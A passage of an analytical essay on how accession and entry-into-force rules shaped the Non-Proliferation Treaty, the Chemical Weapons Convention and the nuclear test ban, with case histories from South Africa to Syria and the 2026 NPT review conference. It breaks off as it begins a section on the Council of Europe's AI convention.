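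South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk's government decided to dismantle them. It acceded to the treaty in July 1991 and concluded its safeguards agreement that September, but did not disclose the bombs until March 1993. De Klerk said then that the settlement in Angola and Namibia and the end of the Cold War had removed the need for them. The accession procedure did not require South Africa to disclose a past programme, and inspectors had to reconstruct it afterwards.

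Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became independent with Soviet warheads on their territory. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 they committed to joining the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. Ukraine hesitated longest. It held about 1,900 strategic warheads and claimed ownership of them, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. In January 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and other compensation.

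Ukraine acceded to the treaty on 5 December 1994. The same day, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Belarus and Kazakhstan received matching documents. Ukraine's parliament had already declared that it would regard the use of force by a nuclear-weapon state as an extraordinary event that threatened Ukraine's supreme interests, which is the treaty's ground for withdrawal. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, but Ukraine has stayed in the treaty.

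Article IX gave Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine no room to bargain. Side agreements on security, money and fuel persuaded them to join. The treaty text was flexible in one respect, because Article II forbids a non-nuclear-weapon state to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons but sets no timetable for removing those already on its soil. Ukraine had been a party for about eighteen months when the last warheads left in June 1996.

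### India, Pakistan and Israel

India objected from the start to the treaty's separate classes for nuclear and non-nuclear states. It would have had to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1968, six years before its first test, and it refused to accept a ban that left China's weapons in place. Officially, it still holds that disarmament must bind everyone equally. In 2008 the external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, spoke of India's commitment to "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination" of nuclear weapons (*Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, 2008). An Indian diplomat repeated the commitment at the United Nations in September 2026, according to IANS's *India reaffirms commitment to nuclear weapons-free world at UN meeting* (2026).

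Pakistan has stayed out of the treaty mostly because of India. For decades it offered to join if India did, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India's second round of tests. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but most specialists believe it has had them since the late 1960s. Its governments have argued that the treaty did not stop Iraq, Libya or Iran, all parties to it, from pursuing secret nuclear work.

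These three states could at first have joined as non-nuclear-weapon states despite the 1967 cutoff, but they chose not to. The cutoff matters now because they have weapons. India's first explosion came more than seven years after it, and in 1998 the Security Council stated that neither India nor Pakistan could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. They could join only by disarming, as South Africa did. In 2009 India told the Security Council that there was no question of its doing so.

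The treaty has no clause that would let India join with its weapons, even if every party wanted to admit it. The parties would have to amend Article IX, and China, or any other party on the IAEA board, could block the amendment by refusing it. Another drawback is that India, which built weapons, would receive a better status than states that gave up weapons or weapons research, including South Africa, Ukraine and Sweden.

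### North Korea's entry and exit

North Korea acceded in December 1985, reportedly under pressure from the Soviet Union, which was offering it power reactors. Its safeguards agreement should have been in force by mid-1987 but took effect only in April 1992. During those years North Korea ran a reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and inspectors had no right to examine its whole programme.

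When inspections began, the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the samples. The agency asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

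In January 2003, after a 1994 agreement with the United States collapsed, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the treaty was effective immediately. It argued that only one day remained of the three-month notice period it had begun and then suspended in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The other parties have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid, and the UN still counts North Korea as a party.

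A stricter entry rule might have helped with North Korea, but probably not much. If North Korea had needed a safeguards agreement in force before joining, it could not have been a member for more than six years without inspections. But it might also have stayed outside the treaty, and then the IAEA would have had no right to ask for the evidence that exposed the programme. The exit rule was arguably weaker than the entry rule, because a state can acquire reactors and expertise as a member and then leave with them on three months' notice.

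### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The treaty bars its parties from selling nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards, which in principle gives non-parties less reason to stay out. But until the 1990s most suppliers required safeguards only on the items they sold, so a customer could also run an unsafeguarded programme. Suppliers tightened this condition through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body outside the treaty.

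India's 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group by showing that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could end up in a bomb. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975. They published guidelines for nuclear exports in 1978, and the group was then inactive until 1991. The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes the guidelines as not legally binding. Each of the 48 participating governments applies them through its national law and decides on its own export licences.

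In Warsaw in 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition for new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. A buyer had to open all its nuclear activities to the IAEA, not only the reactor it was buying. The safeguards committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference had recommended this step, partly to give the treaty's members an advantage over outsiders.

The Warsaw rule probably made staying out of the NPT less attractive, but there is little sign that it decided any of the accessions of the 1990s discussed here. South Africa joined before the rule existed, and France and China had announced their decisions before it. Argentina and Brazil joined in 1995 and 1998, but they had agreed to inspection of all their facilities in December 1991, several months before Warsaw, after their new civilian governments had ended a long rivalry. A state could also meet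 the suppliers' condition without joining the NPT, by accepting full safeguards under another agreement.

India bore that expense for years and still did not join. In September 2008 the suppliers changed their rule instead. They adopted the waiver, which the United States had drafted, by consensus, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The waiver's text, in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, lists what India had undertaken to do:

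- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards;
- accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for its civilian facilities;
- withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it;
- bring its export controls into line with the group's guidelines; and
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of material for weapons.

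In return, suppliers may sell to India for peaceful use in its safeguarded civilian facilities. India kept its weapons and unsafeguarded military sites. The Indian prime minister welcomed the end of his country's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" (Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Pakistan and Israel received no such waiver.

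The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) condemned the decision as a violation of the NPT and accused the United States of coercing six governments that had openly opposed it. The legal charge is debatable, since the NPT requires safeguards only on the material a party exports, and India accepted those. The requirement for safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear material came from the suppliers' own 1992 policy, which the NPT's parties endorsed in 1995. The effect on incentives is clearer, because India obtained much of the trade benefit of membership without giving up its weapons. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a country with a large enough market can negotiate its own terms.

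The waiver did not make India a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admits new participants only by consensus. India applied in 2016, but the group's meeting in Seoul that June ended without agreement (Kimball (2016), in *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*). India's foreign ministry blamed "procedural hurdles persistently raised by one country", while a Chinese spokesperson replied that the group itself was divided over states outside the NPT (World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership*). China's negotiator, Wang Qun, called NPT membership a "must" for joining and said the rule was the whole group's (The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames One Country for Tripping It Up*).

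The Nuclear Suppliers Group's published criteria are less strict than Wang suggested. They list factors that governments "should" consider, and a candidate can belong to a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone or an equivalent agreement instead of the NPT. France helped found the group 17 years before it joined the NPT, and Brazil entered the group in 1996, two years before it joined. But Brazil had already renounced nuclear weapons under a regional treaty, and India has not renounced them. Because the group works by consensus, China can block India's admission even if it doesn't persuade the other members.

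Pakistan also applied, as a Council on Foreign Relations analysis of the Seoul meeting noted, which gave China a second reason to resist an exception for India alone. India's application was still pending in May 2026, when the Nordic prime ministers welcomed it in the Norwegian government's *India Nordic Joint Statement*. Meanwhile, India has harmonised its export controls with guidelines it has no vote on. It complained about being in the same position over the Budapest Convention, but it accepted these guidelines because it gained access to nuclear trade.

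### A treaty with two ways in for armed states

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, bans nuclear weapons for all its members without dividing the members into classes. Any state can sign or accede, and Article 4 gives states that have nuclear weapons two ways to join.

Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons before it joins, and must then cooperate with an international authority that verifies the elimination of its programme. If it joins while still armed, it must immediately take its weapons off operational status and, within sixty days, submit a plan for destroying them. The parties decided in 2022 that destruction must take no more than ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. A state that hosts another state's weapons can also join if it has them removed by a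 deadline.

No nuclear-armed state has used either route into the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. South Africa and Kazakhstan are parties, but Article 4's verification route does not apply to them because it covers only states that still had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017. All nine armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has shown any interest in joining since. An easier procedure has not brought them in because they object to giving up their weapons. India has stayed out even though the treaty holds all states to a single standard, which India says it wants.

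The 2017 treaty has therefore grown among states without nuclear weapons. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, reports that 101 states support it, a figure that probably includes signatories that have not ratified, and that the parties took nine decisions by consensus at their first review conference. Consensus is easier to reach when none of the states that would have to disarm is present.

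### Were the fixed categories worth it?

Defenders of the NPT's two classes argue that no treaty would have existed without them. The United States and the Soviet Union were not going to disarm in 1968, so a treaty with equal duties for all would have lacked the two states whose pressure and protection brought in many others. A treaty without a fixed cutoff date would have encouraged testing, since any government could have gained the better status with one explosion. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Alliances, costs and domestic politics also restrained governments, but few specialists think the treaty made no difference.

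Critics call the treaty discriminatory because it made an accident of timing permanent. China, which first tested in 1964, is a lawful nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, while India, which first tested in 1974, can never be one. Article VI was supposed to make the inequality temporary, but it requires only good-faith negotiations and sets no deadline. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear states lost the chance to make a further extension depend on disarmament.

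Much of the disagreement is about whether the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states have kept their side of the bargain. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But none of the five has come close to giving up its weapons, and China's arsenal is growing. The first draft for the 2026 review conference affirmed that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, the last draft left out both that sentence and criticism of states that modernise and expand their arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the conference's failure on the five states' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament.

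The case for dividing countries into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states explains why the treaty began with two classes, but it does not justify keeping them permanently. Critics have not found a version that the nuclear-armed states would join, and none of those states has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

### The 2026 review conference and the threat of withdrawal

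The parties review the treaty every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In May 2026 they failed for an unprecedented third time in a row. The last dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on a reference to Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision.

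Observers disagree about how much the failure depended on a single issue. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over one regional issue, like those over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022, and concludes that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Elbahtimy (2026) followed the final day in New York and writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that other unresolved differences could also have blocked the text. He reports that by then many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the text passed.

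Near-universal membership makes agreement harder, since adversaries such as Iran and the United States must agree on every line. It does not fully explain the failure, because the 2010 review conference reached agreement with almost the same members. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, pointed out that the failure did not change anyone's legal duties. But she also told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if disarmament did not follow.

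Iran has been a party since 1970 and is now debating whether to leave. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a withdrawal bill in September 2026. Two months later Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the parliament's national security committee, said that members were ready to pass a law quickly once the country's leadership decided. His remarks appear in *Fars* (2026), an account of an Iranian report in the Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The leadership had not decided by then, and Iranian politicians have threatened withdrawal before, so the push to withdraw may be meant to pressure Washington.

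If Iran left the treaty, its safeguards agreement would end and inspectors would lose their legal right to visit its sites. Under Article X, Iran decides for itself whether events have put its supreme interests at risk. Attacks by two nuclear-armed states on its safeguarded facilities would be easier to present as such events than anything North Korea cited. The Security Council could still respond with sanctions, but Russia or China could veto them. Because accession is always open, Iran could later rejoin as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

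## The bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty impose the same duties on every party. A state can join either one without anyone's consent. Governments negotiated both in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus, and opened them for signature less than four years apart. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. The test ban is not in force because it requires ratification by 44 particular states, and nine of those ratifications are missing.

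| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | January 1993 | September 1996 |
| Entry threshold | Any 65 ratifications | Ratification by 44 named states |
| Earliest entry into force | Two years after opening | Two years after opening |
| Accession | Free, once the treaty is in force | Free, once the treaty is in force |
| Reservations to the articles | None | None |
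| Trade limits on non-parties | Yes | No |
| Ratifications and accessions | 193 | 179 |

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. A party must declare any chemical weapons it has and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A state that did not sign before the convention entered into force can accede at any time, and the convention binds it 30 days after it deposits its instrument of accession.

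According to the US State Department's *Article XXI*, the Chemical Weapons Convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, so every other government knew that the convention would start on 29 April 1997 whether or not it joined. Another 22 states ratified before that date, making 87 original parties, according to DJILP, a law journal in Denver. The depositary's record, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, shows that 12 of the 22 ratified in the last four days, including the United States, China and South Korea. States may have rushed because original parties could vote on the OPCW's first budget and rules that May, and their citizens could apply to be inspectors.

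Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile at about 40,000 tonnes, missed the date. It ratified in November 1997, within days of Pakistan and Iran. By the end of that year 106 states had joined. Of the 165 signatories, only Israel has not ratified. Another 29 states joined without having signed, all but two of them by accession, including Libya in 2004 and Iraq in 2009.

Governments stated conditions despite the ban on reservations to the articles. China and Pakistan declared that other parties must not abuse challenge inspections, which a party can request at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. Iran reserved the right to withdraw if the OPCW disclosed its confidential information or if others imposed restrictions incompatible with the convention. The US Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent, one of which bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for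 analysis. Other parties could formally object to a reservation but not to a condition like this, so the ban may have made some limits harder to challenge.

### Trade limits on non-parties

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps its export conditions outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wrote trade limits into the treaty. An annex sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them. The limits on selling them to non-parties loosen from the first schedule to the third.

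Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A party may transfer them only to another party, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each transfer. Non-parties have been unable to buy these chemicals from parties since 1997, but they lose little trade as a result because the chemicals are rarely traded.

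Schedule 2 includes chemicals with limited civilian markets, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. For the treaty's first three years, a party could still export these chemicals to a non-party if it obtained an end-use certificate. Since 29 April 2000 it may neither sell them to a non-party nor buy them from one, according to the OPCW (2001). The parties exempted products containing very low concentrations of the chemicals and consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

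Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and now goes into plastics. Parties may still sell these to non-parties, but only with a certificate in which the buyer's government lists the quantities, uses and names of the end users, and promises that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or resell them. The negotiators left open whether to tighten this rule after five years, but the parties have not extended the ban to Schedule 3.

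Each party has to enforce the limits through its own law. The United States published its export rules in the Federal Register (1999), two years after it ratified. In July 2023, only about two-thirds of parties had fully written the rules for reporting transfers into national law (OPCW, 2024). The pressure on a non-party therefore depends on whether its usual suppliers enforce the limits, and the large exporters generally do.

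### The US Senate vote of 1997

The trade limits were meant for states that might want chemical weapons, but they would have applied to the United States too if it had not joined. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby in Washington, had advised the negotiators for years and supported the convention even though it would bring inspectors into its members' plants. It warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. After April 2000, customers in Germany or Japan could buy Schedule 2 chemicals only from parties to the convention. Until then, they would need no paperwork to buy Schedule 3 chemicals from each other.

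Opponents replied that $600 million was about one per cent of the industry's exports, and that inspections would expose trade secrets and burden small companies. Their main objections concerned security. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that inspectors could not reliably catch cheating and that the most dangerous governments would not join. In September 1996, the Clinton administration had withdrawn the convention from a vote because it expected to lose.

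Hungary's ratification the following month gave supporters a deadline. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, and the United States deposited its ratification the next day. Before the final vote, senators struck out five conditions that would have delayed or blocked ratification. One required Russia to ratify first, and another required China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria to do so. North Korea has still not joined, so the second condition would still be keeping the United States out.

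Industry's support mattered because it countered the claim that the convention was bad for business, and because several undecided senators were Republicans. Other things also changed votes. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so ratification required the armed forces to give up little that they wanted to keep. Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate of 1996, endorsed the convention the day before the vote. The president also promised to consider withdrawing if the convention harmed American security. The trade limits probably helped win a close debate, but it is hard to believe they would have been enough if the generals had wanted to keep the weapons.

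The evidence that the limits persuaded other governments to join is weaker. If they had, accessions and ratifications would probably have clustered just before the Schedule 2 ban began. Six states joined in the first four months of 2000, including Malaysia, Colombia and Kazakhstan, compared with eight in all of 1999 and six in the last eight months of 2000. The rise is small and involves few states. Most of the 58 states that joined after the ban began had little chemical industry, and the OPCW also offered them training, legal help and assistance in the event of a chemical attack.

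### Syria's accession in 2013

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes against the Syrian government. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons to avoid the strikes. Five days later Syria deposited its instrument of accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It promised to apply the convention provisionally until the treaty took effect for Syria in October, and declared that joining did not imply recognition of Israel.

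Free accession made this speed possible. A review like the one for Convention 108 would have taken about a year, and accession by invitation could have given any hostile party a veto. Inspectors were in Syria by early October, and the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes Syria had declared left the country in June 2014.

Syria did not stop using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that government forces were responsible for several attacks at the end of March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's secretariat had formally accused a party of breaking the ban on use. In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote, which they had never done to a member before. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let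 inspectors return to look for what his government had hidden.

The case shows the limits of a treaty that admits any state that promises to comply. Syria joined to avoid an attack, and its declaration was incomplete. But accession also removed most of an arsenal that would otherwise have stayed in a country at civil war, and it gave inspectors a legal basis for the work that exposed the later attacks. The accession clause was not enough on its own to produce either result, since Syria could have joined on the same terms at any time since 1997 and did so only when the United States threatened to use force.

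Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt says it will not join while Israel stays out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified, and successive governments have cited its neighbours' weapons. Analysts believe North Korea has thousands of tonnes of chemical agents. South Sudan, independent only since 2011, has no known weapons and has said it intends to join. Israel has a large chemical industry and has gone 26 years without trading Schedule 2 chemicals with the convention's parties, so the trade limits are evidently too weak to change a decision made on security grounds.

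### Why the test ban names 44 states

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) prohibits every nuclear explosion, whether for weapons or for peaceful purposes. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after all the states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it, which has not yet happened. Article XIII allows accession only after entry into force, so no state has acceded. Until then the treaty stays open for signature, and latecomers such as Tonga, which ratified in 2026, sign before ratifying.

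During the negotiations, Britain, China and Russia insisted that the test ban treaty should not take effect without India, Pakistan and Israel, which were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and either had nuclear weapons or could soon have built them. The five recognised nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while those three could still test. Other governments warned that this would give each of the three a veto, and some preferred to require only a set number of ratifications from any countries, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

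The chairman of the talks, Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, needed a neutral-looking criterion that would include all three. An earlier draft used the list of states that would host monitoring stations. After India withdrew its stations from the planned network, the next draft used nuclear reactors instead. Annex 2 lists the states that were members of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of power or research reactors. The date mattered because the conference had admitted 23 new members the day before, including Israel and North Korea.

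India objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date. It also objected to its own place on the list, arguing that other states had no right to make a treaty depend on the consent of a country that had refused it. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India would not sign. India then blocked consensus, and the talks ended in August 1996 without an agreed text. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international physicians' group, calls this unusual, since the conference normally adopted the disarmament treaties it negotiated. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and on 10 September 158 states voted for it. Only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

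The General Assembly vote got the text adopted despite India's veto, but the treaty still could not enter into force without India's ratification. Less than two years later, India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Indian officials had presented the entry clause as an attempt to coerce them, and the clause plausibly strengthened the domestic case for testing before pressure grew. But India had built its bomb long before and had come close to testing in 1995, so the clause was at most a contributing reason.

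### The nine missing states

Thirty-five of the 44 states have ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The remaining state, Russia, revoked its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that scientists could keep old warheads reliable without testing. China signed in 1996 but has not ratified, and many analysts think it is waiting for the United States. Egypt again cites Israel as its reason for not ratifying. Egypt, Israel and North Korea, three of the nine, are also among the four states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

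Indonesia was the last listed state to ratify, in February 2012. That brought the total to 36 of the 44 listed states and 121 others, according to the US State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012). The total has since risen to 179, but the number of listed states among them has fallen to 35. Ratifications by unlisted states, such as Fiji in 1996 and Tonga in 2026, do not affect whether the treaty enters into force.

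Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000. President Putin revoked the ratification in November 2023 because the United States had not ratified, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington. Had the treaty been in force, Russia would have had to use the exit clause in Article IX, which resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's but requires six months' notice instead of three. But the UN's legal office accepts that a state can withdraw its ratification or accession until a treaty enters into force, as Arms Control Law's *Palestine’s withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* notes. An entry threshold that delays a treaty for decades therefore also makes it easier for states that have joined to withdraw. Russia is still a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does.

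The treaty offers no way to shorten the list. Article VII allows amendments only after entry into force, which cannot happen until every listed state has ratified. Since 1999, the states that have ratified have been able to hold conferences to speed up the process, and fourteen had taken place by September 2025. These conferences decide by consensus and cannot waive a ratification. In a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 2025 conference regretted the absence of progress among the listed states "for many years". The parties could in theory agree on a separate instrument to apply the treaty among themselves, as governments did when they reworked the seabed rules of the Law of the Sea Convention in 1994. Few have pressed for this, partly because a ban that applied without the United States and China might reduce the pressure on both to ratify.

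### What works without entry into force

The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to prepare the treaty's verification system, and it is still doing so thirty years later. People usually call it by the name of the body that will replace it, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The commission has a secretariat in Vienna and had a budget of about $139 million in 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025*.

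The organisation's International Monitoring System detects explosions with seismic sensors on land, hydrophones in the oceans and infrasound detectors, and it samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified, and 89 countries hosted the network. China and the United States run stations though neither has ratified the treaty, and the organisation certified another Chinese station in 2025. Payment is less reliable, as signatories had paid about 84 per cent of their 2025 dues by the end of the year, compared with about 95 per cent a year earlier.

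The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to the CTBTO (2026). Parties will gain the right to request on-site inspections only once the treaty is in force. If the executive council approves a request, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty but must let the inspectors in.

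States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than a dozen in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed the test ban treaty, carried out all the known tests in that recent period. The United States accuses China and Russia, which both signed, of testing in secret. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, India and Pakistan have kept voluntary moratoria since 1998, and North Korea announced one in 2018.

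It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty produced. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the negotiations began. France and China carried out their last tests in 1996, China's only weeks before the text was finished, which suggests that the coming ban determined when both stopped. Computer simulation has also made tests less necessary for states that have tested many times. The treaty has probably made a return to testing more embarrassing. Signatories also have the usual interim duty not to defeat its purpose, although the United States may have ended its own duty in 2018, when the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification.

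### The dispute over renewed testing

In late October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was ambiguous. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people took the order to mean missile tests. Days later the president told an interviewer that Russia and China were testing and that the United States would too. Both countries denied testing.

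On 6 February 2026 an American under-secretary of state accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Another official said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber to muffle the shock that reaches seismic sensors. The CTBTO confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events on the day of the alleged test, twelve seconds apart, but said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that it could not determine their cause from the data. It added that the tools for settling such disputes would become available only when the treaty was in force. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* places both events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the site. China called the accusation false.

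By October 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive testing. On 30 September it set off a conventional explosion in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. Such visits would give the two governments some of what on-site inspections would have, but without a neutral inspector.

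The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) argues that an American nuclear test would set off a chain of others, and that nuclear powers should agree on technical checks at their old test sites without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Losey's *Experts* (2025) reports that specialists also expect rivals to gain more than the United States from new tests, because the United States has conducted more than half of all tests and could lose its lead in test data. Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but its position would be more persuasive if it had not withdrawn its own ratification.

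### How much the thresholds explain

If the Chemical Weapons Convention had required ratification by the same 44 states as the test ban treaty, it would not be in force today, because Egypt, Israel and North Korea are on that list and are not parties to the convention. There would be no binding inspections under it, and Syria could not have acceded in 2013, because accession opens only after the convention enters into force.

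If the test ban had required any 65 ratifications, it would have reached that number around the end of 2000 and entered into force in 2001, with Britain, France, Russia and Japan among its parties. Russia could then have left only through the exit clause. But the treaty would not have bound the United States, China, India or Pakistan, and inspectors would have had no right to visit Lop Nur. A lower threshold would therefore have produced a working treaty but would not have settled the dispute that now threatens the test ban.

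The swap assumes that governments would have behaved the same way under a different clause, which is doubtful. Britain, China and Russia might have rejected a test ban that could take effect without India and Pakistan, and there might then have been no text to sign. China might have felt more pressure to ratify a treaty already in force, as it did in April 1997, or it might have stayed out and resumed testing. Statistical work on many treaties can help with such questions but cannot show what these governments would have done.

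The clauses also differed in what a government would lose by delaying ratification. A government that delayed ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 1997 knew it would miss the start and, after three years, lose some trade. Under the test ban, a listed state can stop the treaty from taking effect for everyone by delaying, and it loses nothing. That probably explains some of the difference between the two Senate votes, but not all of it. In October 1999 the test ban had only about 50 ratifications, so even a threshold of 65 would not have given its supporters a deadline.

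The largest difference between the two bans is in the weapons themselves. By the 1990s most armed forces saw chemical weapons as unpleasant to store and of little use against an enemy with protective equipment, and the United States could deter a chemical attack by other means. Nuclear weapons, however, were the basis of US defence, and many senators thought that testing kept them reliable, so no treaty clause could have made giving up nuclear tests as easy as giving up chemical weapons.

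A penalty like the chemical trade limits would also have been hard to add to the test ban. A party can refuse to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party, but nuclear tests are not traded. The nearest equivalent would have been to cut non-parties off from nuclear fuel and technology, to which suppliers already attached separate safeguards conditions. Governments put that kind of pressure on India after its 1998 tests, then lifted it in stages without obtaining India's signature.

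## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, covers the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its accession rule closely follows the Budapest Convention's. A state that took no part in the drafting needs an invitation, to which every party must agree. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a notice from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. They opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. No state has used the accession rule, because the convention is not yet in force. Its first two years provide more evidence about the drafters' other choices, such as who could sign, how many ratifications the treaty needs,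 and what they conceded to keep some governments in the talks.

### What the convention requires

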